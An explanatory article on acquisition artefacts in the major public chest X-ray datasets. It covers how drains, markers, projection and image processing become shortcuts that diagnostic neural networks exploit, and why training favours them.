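# Acquisition artefacts in chest X-ray datasets and the diagnostic models that exploit them

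## Chest X-ray datasets and what a shortcut is

A chest X-ray is an image of the heart, lungs and ribs, made by sending a short pulse of X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Bone stops much of the beam and appears white, while air lets it through and appears black. The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging examination in the world, and hospitals with too few radiologists (doctors who interpret such images) have a practical interest in software that could read some of them. From 2017 onwards, several research groups released very large collections of chest X-rays with disease labels. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), much current research on such software still relies on four of these collections.

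The software is usually a neural network, or model, whose weights are adjusted during training until its output matches the labels on the training images. The labels don't specify which part of an image the model should use. An X-ray also contains signs of how it was taken and how the patient has been treated, such as a letter in the corner, a cable, a lying posture, or the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machines. An acquisition artefact, or artefact for short, is anything visible or measurable in an X-ray that comes from taking, processing or storing the image, or from treating the patient, and that is not the disease in question.

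Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which collapses part or all of the lung. Doctors usually treat a larger one with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The drain appears in every X-ray until staff remove it. A model that uses the drain as a shortcut will therefore give high scores to many patients whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax, and may give a low score to a new patient with an untreated one.

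### From the order to the stored file

A doctor orders each examination for a stated reason, and the order already separates patients by how ill they are. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) lists the examination codes for its images, which come from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Orders for the standard pair of views, one from the back and one from the side, account for 65.94% of the images, and orders for a portable X-ray account for 33.49%. A few rare codes are used only to check a catheter or tube while staff are inserting it.

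In the standard frontal view, called the PA (postero-anterior) projection, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back. Patients who cannot stand have an AP (antero-posterior) projection instead. A radiographer brings a mobile machine to the bed and places the detector behind the patient, who sits up or lies flat, and the beam enters from the front. The heart looks bigger in an AP image because it lies towards the front of the chest, which is farther from the detector than in a PA image. X-rays spread out from a small source, so an organ's shadow grows with its distance from the detector. If the source is at distance D from the detector and the organ is at distance d, the shadow is D/(D − d) times the organ's true size.

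For this reason, a radiologist checks the projection before reading anything else. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) warn that a model trained on few AP images may mistake the enlarged heart shadow in these images for cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart. Posture also changes how a disease looks. Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) collects at the base of the chest with a curved upper edge when the patient stands, and spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies down.

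The radiographer marks the patient's left or right side with a laterality marker, a letter or metal token that shows in the image. Many machines also write text into the picture, such as the patient's position and the time. This text replaces the pixels beneath it before the image reaches the hospital's archive, so the original pixels cannot be recovered. Some of the text identifies the ward. Johnson and colleagues report that reviewers checking 6,900 of the Boston images for leftover personal data paused to consider inscriptions such as "MICU", a common abbreviation for a medical intensive care unit. To prepare the images for release, the same team's software covered suspected names and dates with black boxes, which are themselves artefacts.

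Exposure, the amount of radiation used, also affects the image. It is the product of the X-ray tube's current and the time the tube is on. In the Spanish images that Bustos and colleagues collected, exposure was higher for side views than for frontal ones, and higher with computed radiography, an older cassette-based technique, than with digital detectors. It also fell over the years. Brightness and noise can therefore carry information about the equipment and the date. The manufacturer's software then turns the detector's readings into a viewable picture, adjusting contrast and sharpness in its own way, and the radiographer may crop the edges.

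The finished image goes into the archive as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which holds the pixels together with fields such as the manufacturer, projection and exposure. Machines differ in whether the lowest pixel value means black or white. Bustos and colleagues left out 5,652 of the 168,171 images in their initial set because the file did not include the convention or used the less common one.

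Training needs smaller and more uniform files, which each group of researchers made differently. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, applied the display settings stored in each DICOM file and shrank images from typically 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. For the Boston images, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, rescaled pixel values to 0 to 255, inverted them where necessary, applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the values so that each shade of grey occurs about equally often, and saved the result as a compressed JPEG. Bustos and colleagues kept the full size. Rafferty and Rajan point out that these processing methods leave characteristic intensity patterns. A model may recognise these patterns where a human reader sees only a slightly greyer picture.

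Researchers often reduce the images further for training. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) fed their network images of 320 by 320 pixels, which have less than 2% as many pixels as a 3,000 by 2,000 original. Shrinking an image mostly removes fine detail, such as the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. A metal letter or a thick tube is likely to remain easier to see.

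Severity of illness affects several steps along this route. The sickest patients are X-rayed lying down, with a portable machine and in the AP projection, and their images are the most likely to contain drains, tubes and the name of an intensive care ward. Hospitals also X-ray them repeatedly. Patients in the Spanish collection had 1.62 examinations on average, but at least one had more than a hundred. The manufacturer's processing has nothing to do with the patient, but it can also vary with severity if the portable machines on the wards come from a different maker than the fixed one in the radiology department.

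### The four main public datasets

ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It began as ChestX-ray8, with eight disease labels, which Wang and colleagues soon expanded to fourteen. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital and covers inpatients and outpatients. MIMIC-CXR comes from Boston, and PadChest comes from the San Juan hospital in Alicante.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Projections | Source of the labels |
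|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Frontal only | Text mining of reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Frontal and lateral | Rule-based software applied to reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | 253,714 frontal, 123,246 lateral | Two rule-based tools applied to reports |
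| PadChest | San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,625 | PA, lateral, AP sitting and lying; few rib and paediatric views | Physicians for 27,593 of 109,931 reports, a neural network for the rest |

Each dataset comes from a single hospital, so the mix of patients differs. AP images make up roughly 12% of PadChest, while a third of MIMIC-CXR comes from portable AP examinations. (The PadChest share is approximate because the published counts by projection add up to slightly more than the final set.) For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues selected everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then included all the chest X-rays those people had at the hospital in that period, on any ward. Rafferty and Rajan's description of MIMIC-CXR as intensive care data is therefore too narrow.

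The share of images or patients with pneumothorax varies even more. It is 9.2% of examinations in CheXpert, based on Irvin and colleagues' labels, about 4.7% of images in ChestX-ray14, and 4.1% of examinations in MIMIC-CXR. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives 0.4% for PadChest. Part of the gap may come from reporting and labelling habits, but with a twentyfold range, a model can infer a good deal about how likely the label is from the hospital alone.

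Researchers often pool the datasets. *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images* (2020), for instance, combined 551,383 frontal images from the three American collections, including 191,027 from CheXpert's training set.

Later releases have filled some gaps. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) adds radiology reports, DICOM images and patient demographics to the Stanford collection. With the reports, researchers can check a label against the sentence it came from. ChestX-ray14 has no label for devices, so Cheplygina and colleagues marked by hand whether a chest drain is visible in 3,709 of its pneumothorax images (*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, 2023).

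### How a report becomes a label

The labels for these hundreds of thousands of images come from the reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. Software produced most of the labels by searching those reports for disease names, and no radiologist looked at the images specifically to label them.

The CheXpert labeller of Irvin and colleagues works in three stages. It first searches only the Impression, the short summary that closes a report, for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up. It then uses rules about the grammar of the sentence to classify each mention as negative ("no evidence of pneumothorax"), uncertain or positive. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a rule for uncertainty has to apply first, because a negation rule would otherwise match the word "exclude". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Finally, the labeller combines the mentions of each disease.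 One positive mention makes the label positive, and if there is none, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain. A disease with no mentions is left blank.

Blank labels are common. In MIMIC-CXR, about three-quarters of reports have no positive, negative or uncertain label for pneumothorax. Users usually treat a blank as a negative, and in Irvin and colleagues' table of label frequencies the positive, uncertain and negative shares add up to 100%, with no separate category for blanks. This assumption is fairly safe for a serious disease but much less safe for devices, because radiologists do not mention every catheter or pacemaker. Bustos and colleagues note that whether they do depends on the clinical context, the department that requested the image and even the radiologist's workload. The CheXpert label "Support Devices", which is positive in 56.4% of examinations, therefore probably undercounts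 devices.

The labels match the reports quite well for common diseases. In 900 reports that two people annotated by hand, Wang and colleagues' software found 98.8% of the true pneumothorax labels, and 94.3% of the pneumothorax labels it assigned were correct. The network that labelled most of the PadChest reports reached an F1 score of 0.94 on test sentences when all labels were counted together (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels found, and 1 is perfect). The score drops to 0.49 when averaged over the separate labels, which gives a rare finding as much weight as a common one.

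Some labelling errors are plain misreadings of the report. Rafferty and Rajan print a MIMIC-CXR report whose summary is "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", for an image labelled positive for pneumonia. Wang and colleagues' paper includes a sample report of clear lungs "without infiltrate or effusion", for which the software recorded an infiltration.

A label can match the report without matching the image. One report often covers a frontal and a lateral view, and both views get its labels even if only one shows the finding. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) had a radiologist review about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a collection of arm X-rays. The review found wrong labels and hidden stratification, in which a single label covers groups of images that differ in important ways. Oakden-Rayner concluded that checking a dataset requires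 looking at the images.

Treatment creates such groups. Suppose a patient arrives with a collapsed lung, receives a drain, and has another X-ray the next morning that still shows a little air. Both reports mention a pneumothorax and both images get the positive label, although the diagnosis was in question only for the first. Once the lung has expanded again, the label turns negative, but the drain may stay in for a while. A sample report from Wang and colleagues describes such a case, with the tip of the drain at the top of the left lung and no pneumothorax. Drains therefore appear in both positive and negative images, and how strongly they predict the label depends on how often doctors take another image before the air has gone.

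Follow-up reports are also hard to label, because radiologists often write only that nothing has changed. PadChest labels such sentences "Unchanged". Bustos and colleagues tell users to replace this label with the finding from the patient's earlier report or to delete it, because a model cannot learn it from a single image.

### Shortcut, confounder and the measurement of performance

A shortcut is an artefact or other feature that a model uses because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it is not evidence of the disease. For example, a pneumothorax model takes a shortcut if it raises its score because it has found a chest drain. Shortcuts can also come from the patient rather than the equipment. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists age, sex and body size, which models can estimate from an X-ray, and the presence of a second disease.

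A confounder is a factor linked both to how an image looks and to how common the disease is. When CheXpert and PadChest are combined, the hospital is a confounder for pneumothorax, because the Stanford images look different from the Alicante ones and carry the label about twenty times as often. The confounder is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model exploits the visible trace it leaves in the images.

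Studies mostly report performance as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Irvin and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.97 for pleural effusion, so it ranked the image with fluid higher in 97 of 100 such pairs.

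A small calculation shows how much of an AUC an artefact could supply. Imagine a detector that knows nothing about lungs and outputs 1 if it sees a drain and 0 otherwise. Let a share p of the images with pneumothorax contain a drain, and a share q of the images without. The detector ranks a pair correctly with probability p(1 − q) and ties with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding half the ties gives

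AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

With invented values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the result is 0.725. That would be a mediocre score for a diagnostic model, but the detector reaches it without using any information about the lung, and it misses the half of pneumothorax patients who have no drain.

An internal test uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Irvin and colleagues, for example, tested their model on 500 further examinations from Stanford. An external test uses images from other hospitals, as when Cooke and colleagues trained a model on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on PadChest and CheXpert. In an internal test, drains, markers and processing correlate with disease much as they did in training, so a shortcut still helps the model and the score does not reveal it. Better labels do not solve this problem, because they don't change the images. Five radiologists supplied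 the reference reading for each of the 500 Stanford examinations, which removed the labeller's mistakes but left the devices and markers in place.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

To use an artefact, a model must be able to detect it, which requires the artefact to be in the image. However, showing that an artefact is in the image does not establish that a model can detect it, and showing that a model can detect it does not establish that the model uses it.

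Researchers can establish that an artefact is present without using a model. By looking at the images or counting device labels, they can find that drains or portable projections occur, perhaps more often with the disease than without it. This shows that a model could use the artefact as a shortcut.

To test whether an image's pixels hold enough information to detect an artefact, researchers train a model to find only that artefact. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of the four datasets an image came from. The best network still had an average F1 score of 98.96 out of 100 when everything except the heart, the lungs and the adjoining large vessels was blacked out, whereas guessing would give about 25. None of these networks diagnosed disease, so the result does not show whether a pneumonia model uses the same traces.

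Showing that a diagnostic model uses an artefact requires evidence from the model itself. The most direct method is to alter one feature of an image, keep the rest as constant as possible and see whether the output changes. Comparing the model's outputs for patients with and without a chest drain is easier but less conclusive, because the two groups may also differ in pneumothorax size, and a model that used only the appearance of the lung would then score them differently too.

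A model proven to use a shortcut does not necessarily harm patients. If drains and pneumothorax occur together as they did in training, a model that relies on drains may rank most patients correctly. The harm falls on untreated patients whose pneumothorax it misses and recovered patients it wrongly flags, or arises when a hospital with different practices installs it. A lower AUC in an external test is suggestive but ambiguous, because the patients, labelling and difficulty of the cases change along with the artefacts. Identifying the patients for whom the model fails and linking those failures to the artefact would provide stronger evidence. For clinical use, Bustos and colleagues go further and ask for prospective studies at several hospitals that measure health outcomes and compare them with usual practice.

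## Artefacts found by looking at the images

Dack and Dai printed one randomly chosen image from each of the four main datasets and pointed out suspicious marks in all four. Such marks appear most often in the top two corners. An artefact can become a shortcut only if it is correlated with a disease, so an inventory must also record why each artefact is there and which patients have it.

### Markers and burnt-in text

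A laterality marker appears as a white L or R, usually near the edge of the image. It is white because a metal token blocked the X-ray beam or because software added the letter afterwards. Its shape and position depend on the hospital and often on the individual radiographer. The marker has no inherent connection with disease, but it becomes correlated with disease if the portable machine used for bedridden patients has a different token from the fixed machine. At Mount Sinai hospital in New York, a metal token indicated where an image came from.

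Burnt-in text is more directly linked to illness. Johnson and colleagues found positions, times, ward names and notes on technique, such as "prt rr slot 11", in the Boston images. "Supine" or "portable" usually means that the patient was too ill to stand, so such text tends to accompany pleural effusion, pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). The team's software located text by its strong contrast with the background and its uniform pixel value, which should also make it easy for a neural network to detect.

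None of the four datasets has a count of markers or text. The Stanford images in *CheXpert Plus* come with 47 DICOM fields, including BurnedInAnnotation. The DICOM standard reserves this field for text that could identify the patient and the date, so an image with only an "L" need not be flagged. The closest figure to a count comes from the privacy check in Boston, where reviewers set aside 180 of 6,900 images (2.6%) for a second look. This is how often reviewers hesitated, and the share of images with some text is probably much higher.

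### Tubes, lines and implants

PadChest has the most detailed record of medical devices. Bustos and colleagues gave each common type of device its own label and counted how many of the 109,931 examinations have that label. The third column below is inferred from what each device is used for, not from counts of how often devices and diseases appear together.

| Device | Appearance in a frontal image | Labels it tends to accompany | PadChest examinations |
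|---|---|---|---|
| Central venous catheter (central line), for drugs and fluids | Thin line from the neck or collarbone towards the heart | Oedema and effusion; also pneumothorax, which insertion can cause | 6,104 (5.6%) |
| Feeding tube through the nose | Long thin line down the middle and into the stomach | Pneumonia, often from inhaled food or fluid | 5,827 (5.3%) |
| Pacemaker or other implanted electrical device | Metal case below the collarbone, with wires to the heart | Cardiomegaly and oedema | 4,286 (3.9%), of which 2,614 have the label "pacemaker" |
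| Endotracheal tube, for breathing, through the mouth | Line down the windpipe that ends above its fork | Pneumonia, oedema, partial collapse of the lung | 2,456 (2.2%) |
| Tracheostomy tube, for breathing, through the neck | Short curved tube at the base of the neck | Pneumonia and other complications of a long stay | 1,839 (1.7%) |
| Chest drain | Tube between the ribs, with a white stripe along it | Pneumothorax and effusion | 607 (0.6%) |

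These counts include only devices that a radiologist mentioned, so the true numbers are higher. PadChest has more examinations with a drain (607) than with a pneumothorax (440). At least 167 examinations therefore have a drain but no pneumothorax label, either because the drain was removing fluid or because the lung had already re-expanded. At most 72% of the examinations with a drain can have the label, so a drain is a weaker sign of pneumothorax in PadChest than one might expect.

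Surgery also leaves visible traces. PadChest labels 2,056 examinations for sternotomy and 992 for artificial heart valves, both of which point to heart disease. In a sternotomy, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone and closes it with wire loops that stay visible on X-rays for life. Breast implants, labelled in 382 examinations, mostly indicate the patient's sex.

Rafferty and Rajan say that breathing tubes, drains and ventilator equipment are frequent in MIMIC-CXR, and that pacemakers and defibrillators in CheXpert act as proxies for chronic heart disease. Neither statement can be confirmed from the published labels, because both datasets group all devices under one heading.

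### Why "Support Devices" cannot isolate chest drains

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use a single label, "Support Devices", for drains, breathing tubes, central lines, pacemakers and similar devices. In the training data that Irvin and colleagues describe, 105,831 examinations are positive for this label and 17,313 are positive for pneumothorax. Even if every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, at most about 16% of the examinations positive for "Support Devices" would be pneumothorax cases. A researcher who compares images with and without the label is mostly comparing patients with and without central lines and breathing tubes.

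In PadChest, drains account for about 3% of the roughly 21,000 labels for tubes, catheters and electrical devices. The share at Stanford is probably higher because pneumothorax is much more common there, but the Stanford label doesn't distinguish drains from other devices. Restricting the comparison to patients with pneumothorax helps only a little. A patient with a positive device label may have a drain, or may have a central line whose insertion punctured the lung and no drain yet. The comparison then places untreated patients, whose cases matter most, in the group with devices.

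A missing label is also hard to interpret. In *CheXpert Plus*, 51.9% of images are labelled positive for devices, 2.8% are explicitly negative and 44.9% have no mention of them. For almost every "device-free" image, the radiologist wrote nothing about devices.

The software detects mentions of devices in reports reasonably well. On 687 Boston reports labelled by a radiologist, its phrase list found 97% of the true mentions, and 82% of the mentions it flagged were correct. Yet only 28.8% of MIMIC-CXR examinations are positive, about half the share in CheXpert, although Johnson and colleagues used the same phrase list. This is hard to reconcile with the common view of MIMIC-CXR as the dataset full of intensive care equipment. Either Stanford's patients had more devices or its radiologists mentioned them more often, and the labels don't show which.

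### Tube labels made by hand

Someone has to look at the images to separate drains from other devices. Cheplygina and colleagues did this for parts of ChestX-ray14 and PadChest and released the annotations as NEATX (non-expert annotations of tubes in X-rays). Two team members without medical training labelled the images after studying guides to tubes and drains in X-rays.

The team started with the 5,302 ChestX-ray14 images labelled with pneumothorax. A radiologist had already marked drains in 1,592 of these for an earlier study, so the team excluded them and all other images of the same patients, leaving 3,709. Two annotators independently rated each image as 0 for certain absence, 1 for certain presence, one of three values in between, or "invalid", for instance if the image was not frontal. The final set contains the 3,543 images on which both were certain. This rule keeps the labels clean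 but probably excludes many faint or half-hidden drains. The team also took 1,011 PadChest images that already had a label for a chest drain, a tracheostomy tube, a feeding tube or an endotracheal tube, and labelled them for all four devices.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two sources agree on a share *a* of the images and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa against the PadChest labels was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for drains, but agreement was only moderate for feeding and endotracheal tubes.

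PadChest's labels come from reports, and software extracted about 90% of them for these images, so the paper overstates the result by presenting it as agreement with experts. When the annotators and the labels disagree, the annotators may have overlooked a tube, or the radiologist may have seen it and not recorded it. Both explanations are plausible for feeding tubes, which are thin and so routine that they are easy to leave out of a report.

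The non-expert labels have been compared with those of a radiologist who looked at the images only for ChestX-ray14, and only indirectly, because the radiologist labelled different images. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on held-out non-expert labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two portions of the radiologist's labels. This is good evidence that the non-expert labels are fit for training a detector, but weaker evidence that any single label is correct, since scattered mistakes tend to average out during training. The team cautions that they spent considerable effort learning the task, so hurried crowdworkers might do worse.

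Every ChestX-ray14 image the team chose is positive for pneumothorax, so others can use the labels to measure how often a drain appears with a pneumothorax, but not how often one appears without it. The strength of a shortcut depends on the difference between these two rates. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) provides non-expert drain labels for part of CheXpert, again only for pneumothorax cases. Automatic drain labels could cover the negative images too, but they contain errors.

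### Cables, clothing and other objects on the body

Patients in monitored beds wear electrocardiogram (ECG) electrodes on the chest, and the cables appear in the image as thin curved lines that end in clips or small discs. Oxygen tubing runs over the shoulders. Necklaces, buttons, bra fastenings and braided hair also show up. Staff attach monitoring cables to patients whose condition might change, so the cables tend to accompany every label for acute illness, including atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue. Clothing and jewellery tend not to accompany these labels. A patient who arrives unconscious may still be wearing them, but so may a fairly healthy outpatient who forgot to take off a necklace.

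The four datasets provide no usable count of any of these objects. PadChest has a label for external foreign bodies, but it covers only 34 examinations, or 0.03%. A hospital that monitors its inpatients would produce more images with cables in a few days. The count is low because radiologists see cables constantly and have no reason to report them.

### Projection, posture and positioning

The projection leaves several signs besides the size of the heart. In a PA image, the shoulder blades lie outside the lungs because the patient rolls the shoulders forward against the detector. The image also shows a bubble of air in the stomach, below the left side of the diaphragm. In an AP image, the shoulder blades often overlap the lungs. AP images and images taken with the patient lying down are associated with effusion, oedema and pneumonia, as well as most of the devices in the table above.

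Weak or sedated patients are also harder to position. If the body is rotated, the inner ends of the collarbones lie at unequal distances from the spine and one lung looks darker than the other. If the patient cannot lift their head, the chin covers the tops of the lungs, where a small pneumothorax collects when the patient is upright. The arms may lie along the body or across the edge of the image. In PadChest, 1,813 examinations (1.6%) have a label indicating that the radiologist called the technique suboptimal. The label doesn't distinguish rotation from a shallow breath or poor exposure, and there are no separate counts for rotation, arms or chin.

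Projection, by contrast, is well recorded. CheXpert has a field for AP or PA, and PadChest also separates AP images by posture, with 14,355 lying and 5,158 upright. Researchers can therefore train on PA images only, or compare a model's results within each projection. But according to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025), hospitals often code the view position and laterality of X-rays incorrectly, so these fields may need to be checked by hand. In PadChest, 20,367 images had no usable projection in the file, so Bustos and colleagues used a neural network to assign one. They warn against training another projection classifier on these images, because it would reproduce the first one's errors.

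### Borders, greyscale and compression

Radiographers collimate the X-ray beam, narrowing it with metal shutters to spare the rest of the body. The area outside the beam appears as a plain border with straight edges, which the machine's software may blacken or crop. Later processing can add another border, called padding, to make the image square. Portable images may have tilted or uneven borders because the machine and the detector are harder to line up at a bedside. Images of children show more of the body, and their frames come in many sizes. Bustos and colleagues mapped how much each pixel varied across samples of PadChest images. The variation was greatest near the edges, and the frames appeared as horizontal and vertical lines in the children's map.

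None of the four datasets has a field for collimation, but image dimensions help find the most extreme cases. PadChest images range from 118 to 4,280 pixels in height and from 20 to 4,280 in width, and an image 20 pixels wide cannot be a usable picture of a chest.

An image's noise and contrast depend on the exposure and the machine's manufacturer. PadChest has fields for the manufacturer, tube current, exposure time and number of bits per pixel, and *CheXpert Plus* added manufacturer and exposure for the Stanford images. Researchers can use these fields to check whether most images of the sickest patients came from one manufacturer's machines. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public datasets do not document such settings.

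Inverted greyscale is the easiest processing fault to see. DICOM files in the MONOCHROME1 format store white as the lowest value, and a program that ignores this produces a photographic negative (*MIRROR*, 2026). The format depends on the machine, so negatives can cluster in one department, as they did among emergency department images at Mount Sinai. The conversion code for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR-JPG corrects the inversion. (Johnson and colleagues describe air as white in the corrected images in one sentence, which is the wrong way round and looks like a slip.) PadChest excluded MONOCHROME1 files, which removed the artefact but may also have removed patients imaged on particular machines.

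Other traces are almost invisible. A detector commonly distinguishes at least 4,096 shades of grey (12 bits), while an ordinary JPEG holds 256 (8 bits), so at least sixteen neighbouring shades merge into one. *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes this loss of grey levels in the public CheXpert images, whose small version also has only about 390 by 320 pixels. JPEG compression then discards fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. *ISLE* (2023) reports that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR-JPG both use this lossy format. Dack and Dai obtained ChestX-ray14 and PadChest as PNG files, whose compression is lossless. They converted everything to JPEG with the same compression setting, but this cannot restore detail lost in an earlier compression. The smaller Vietnamese collection described in *VinDr-CXR* (2020) has DICOM fields for whether an image ever underwent lossy compression, and for the method and ratio used.

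A compression trace has no medical connection to any disease. It matters mainly when researchers pool datasets, because file format then identifies the hospital.

### Before and after the diagnosis

Doctors insert a chest drain after making the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the drain is least reliable for patients who are still undiagnosed. A diagnostic model can ignore the drain without becoming less useful, because the treating doctor already knows whatever the drain indicates.

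Projection, posture, the choice of machine and the ward name in the corner of the image all come from decisions that staff made before anyone read it, so they are present even when the patient is undiagnosed. A model that relies on them gives higher scores to patients in bed and lower scores to those who walked in, which produces false alarms among the very ill and missed disease among the mobile. These features are somewhat predictive because bedridden patients have more effusions, but the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed and has allowed for it. Within a set of bedside images, a score based on projection alone would do no better than chance.

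Unlike a drain, the projection may also be something a model needs to recognise, because it would otherwise make more mistakes about heart size and fluid. The model should therefore correct for projection, whereas a model for pneumothorax should give a drain no weight.

Some devices fit neither description neatly. A central line can cause the pneumothorax that appears on the next image. Staff often order an X-ray only to check where the tip of a new feeding tube lies, so there may be no new disease. An endotracheal tube used to treat another illness makes pneumonia more likely. Researchers need a patient's images in sequence to establish the order of events. *CheXpert Plus* numbers each patient's reports by date and PadChest includes the study date, so researchers can check whether a device was reported before or after a disease, provided the radiologists mentioned both.

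### What inspection misses

Rare artefacts are easy to miss by chance. If an artefact occurs in a share *s* of images, the probability that a reviewer sees at least one example among *n* random images is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3/*s* images. At the PadChest rate for chest drains, that is about 540 examinations, and at the rate for external foreign bodies, it is nearly 10,000. Oakden-Rayner's review of about 700 images was large by the standards of the field. Finding one example shows only that the artefact is present, so to find out whether it accompanies a disease, the reviewer has to count it in images with and without that disease's label.

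Which artefacts people find depends as much on what they expect to see as on how many images they look at. Radiologists learn to look past markers, cables and collimation. PadChest's list of labels is based on what radiologists write, so it has dozens of entries for devices and surgery but none for these artefacts. An engineer might notice the collimation borders at once but overlook a feeding tube.

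Some differences between datasets are invisible to reviewers, however many images they examine. Dack and Dai cropped their images to the lungs and covered the top two corners, where they expected most of the machine marks, with black patches. Their best network still identified the source dataset with an average F1 score of 99.28 out of 100.

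## Why training favours an artefact

An artefact that often accompanies a disease helps a network reduce its average error on the training images. A model that relies on chest drains may therefore be the best possible model for its training data.

### The odds with and without a drain

Suppose half the patients in a training set have pneumothorax, and a drain is present in 75% of the patients with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it. The odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) start at 1. A visible drain multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and its absence by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

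Now take two patients whose lungs look equally suspicious, and let this appearance alone give odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. One patient has a drain and the other does not. If the two clues are independent given the disease, the odds multiply:

- With a drain: 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or 0.86.
- Without a drain: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a probability of 2/5, or 0.40.

If the model predicts 0.40 for the untreated patient, software that raises an alarm at 0.5 would miss the case. But 0.40 is the correct prediction for the training data, because only 40% of patients whose lung looks like this and who have no drain have pneumothorax. Any other prediction would increase the average error on that data.

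If a lung that looks normal gives odds of 1 to 2, the best model classifies 75% of the training patients correctly and has an AUC of 0.81. A model that used only the lung would classify 67% correctly and have an AUC of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the best model's classification of every patient depends only on whether a drain is present.

At another hospital, drains might be equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax. The correct probability of pneumothorax for a suspicious lung is then 0.67 with or without a drain, but the model still outputs 0.86 with one and 0.40 without. If half of each group has a drain, the model's accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC to 0.58, both lower than if it used the lung alone.

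The model fails differently in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. It ranks patients by the lung alone, so its AUC is 0.67, matching the lung-only model's. But all its scores are too low, at 0.40 for suspicious lungs and 0.14 for normal ones, and at the old threshold it misses every case. The AUC alone would not reveal this failure.

### Shortcuts that add no information

In this example the drain is useful because the lung's appearance doesn't perfectly predict the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training can favour a shortcut even when the true feature completely determines the label.

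In one experiment, a model was trained on 1,000 generated examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number was the true feature, which always agreed with the label. Another was a shortcut, which agreed with the label in 90% of the examples and was ten times as large. The rest were random noise. The model, which computed a weighted sum of the numbers, learned to classify every training example correctly. On test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, although the true feature alone would have given a perfect score. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

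Puli and colleagues trace this to the log loss, the usual measure of error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training on it tends towards the smallest weights that keep every example on the correct side by at least a fixed margin. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The model then fits the exceptions by memorising their noise. In support of this explanation, a linear model that must give every example the same margin provably uses only the true feature in this setting.

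Models that detect pneumothorax probably rely on chest drains both because drains add information and because they are easier to learn. Drains add information because some collapses are barely visible and some labels are wrong. Better images and labels would reduce this advantage, but a drain would still be easier to learn than the edge of a lung.

### Why the artefact comes first

The same example shows why a network may learn the artefact early. If all weights start at zero and the labels are +1 and −1, each weight initially moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. This average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the true feature, so the shortcut's weight grows eight times as fast. Its contribution to the output grows eighty times as fast, because the shortcut feature's value is also ten times as large.

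Once a model can use the artefact to classify most training images correctly, less error is left to drive further learning. With the log loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the image has a tenth of the influence it had at 0.5.

A chest drain should be easy to learn because it is long, its stripe contrasts sharply with the lung, and it looks similar from patient to patient. The edge of a collapsed lung, by contrast, is a faint line whose position varies.

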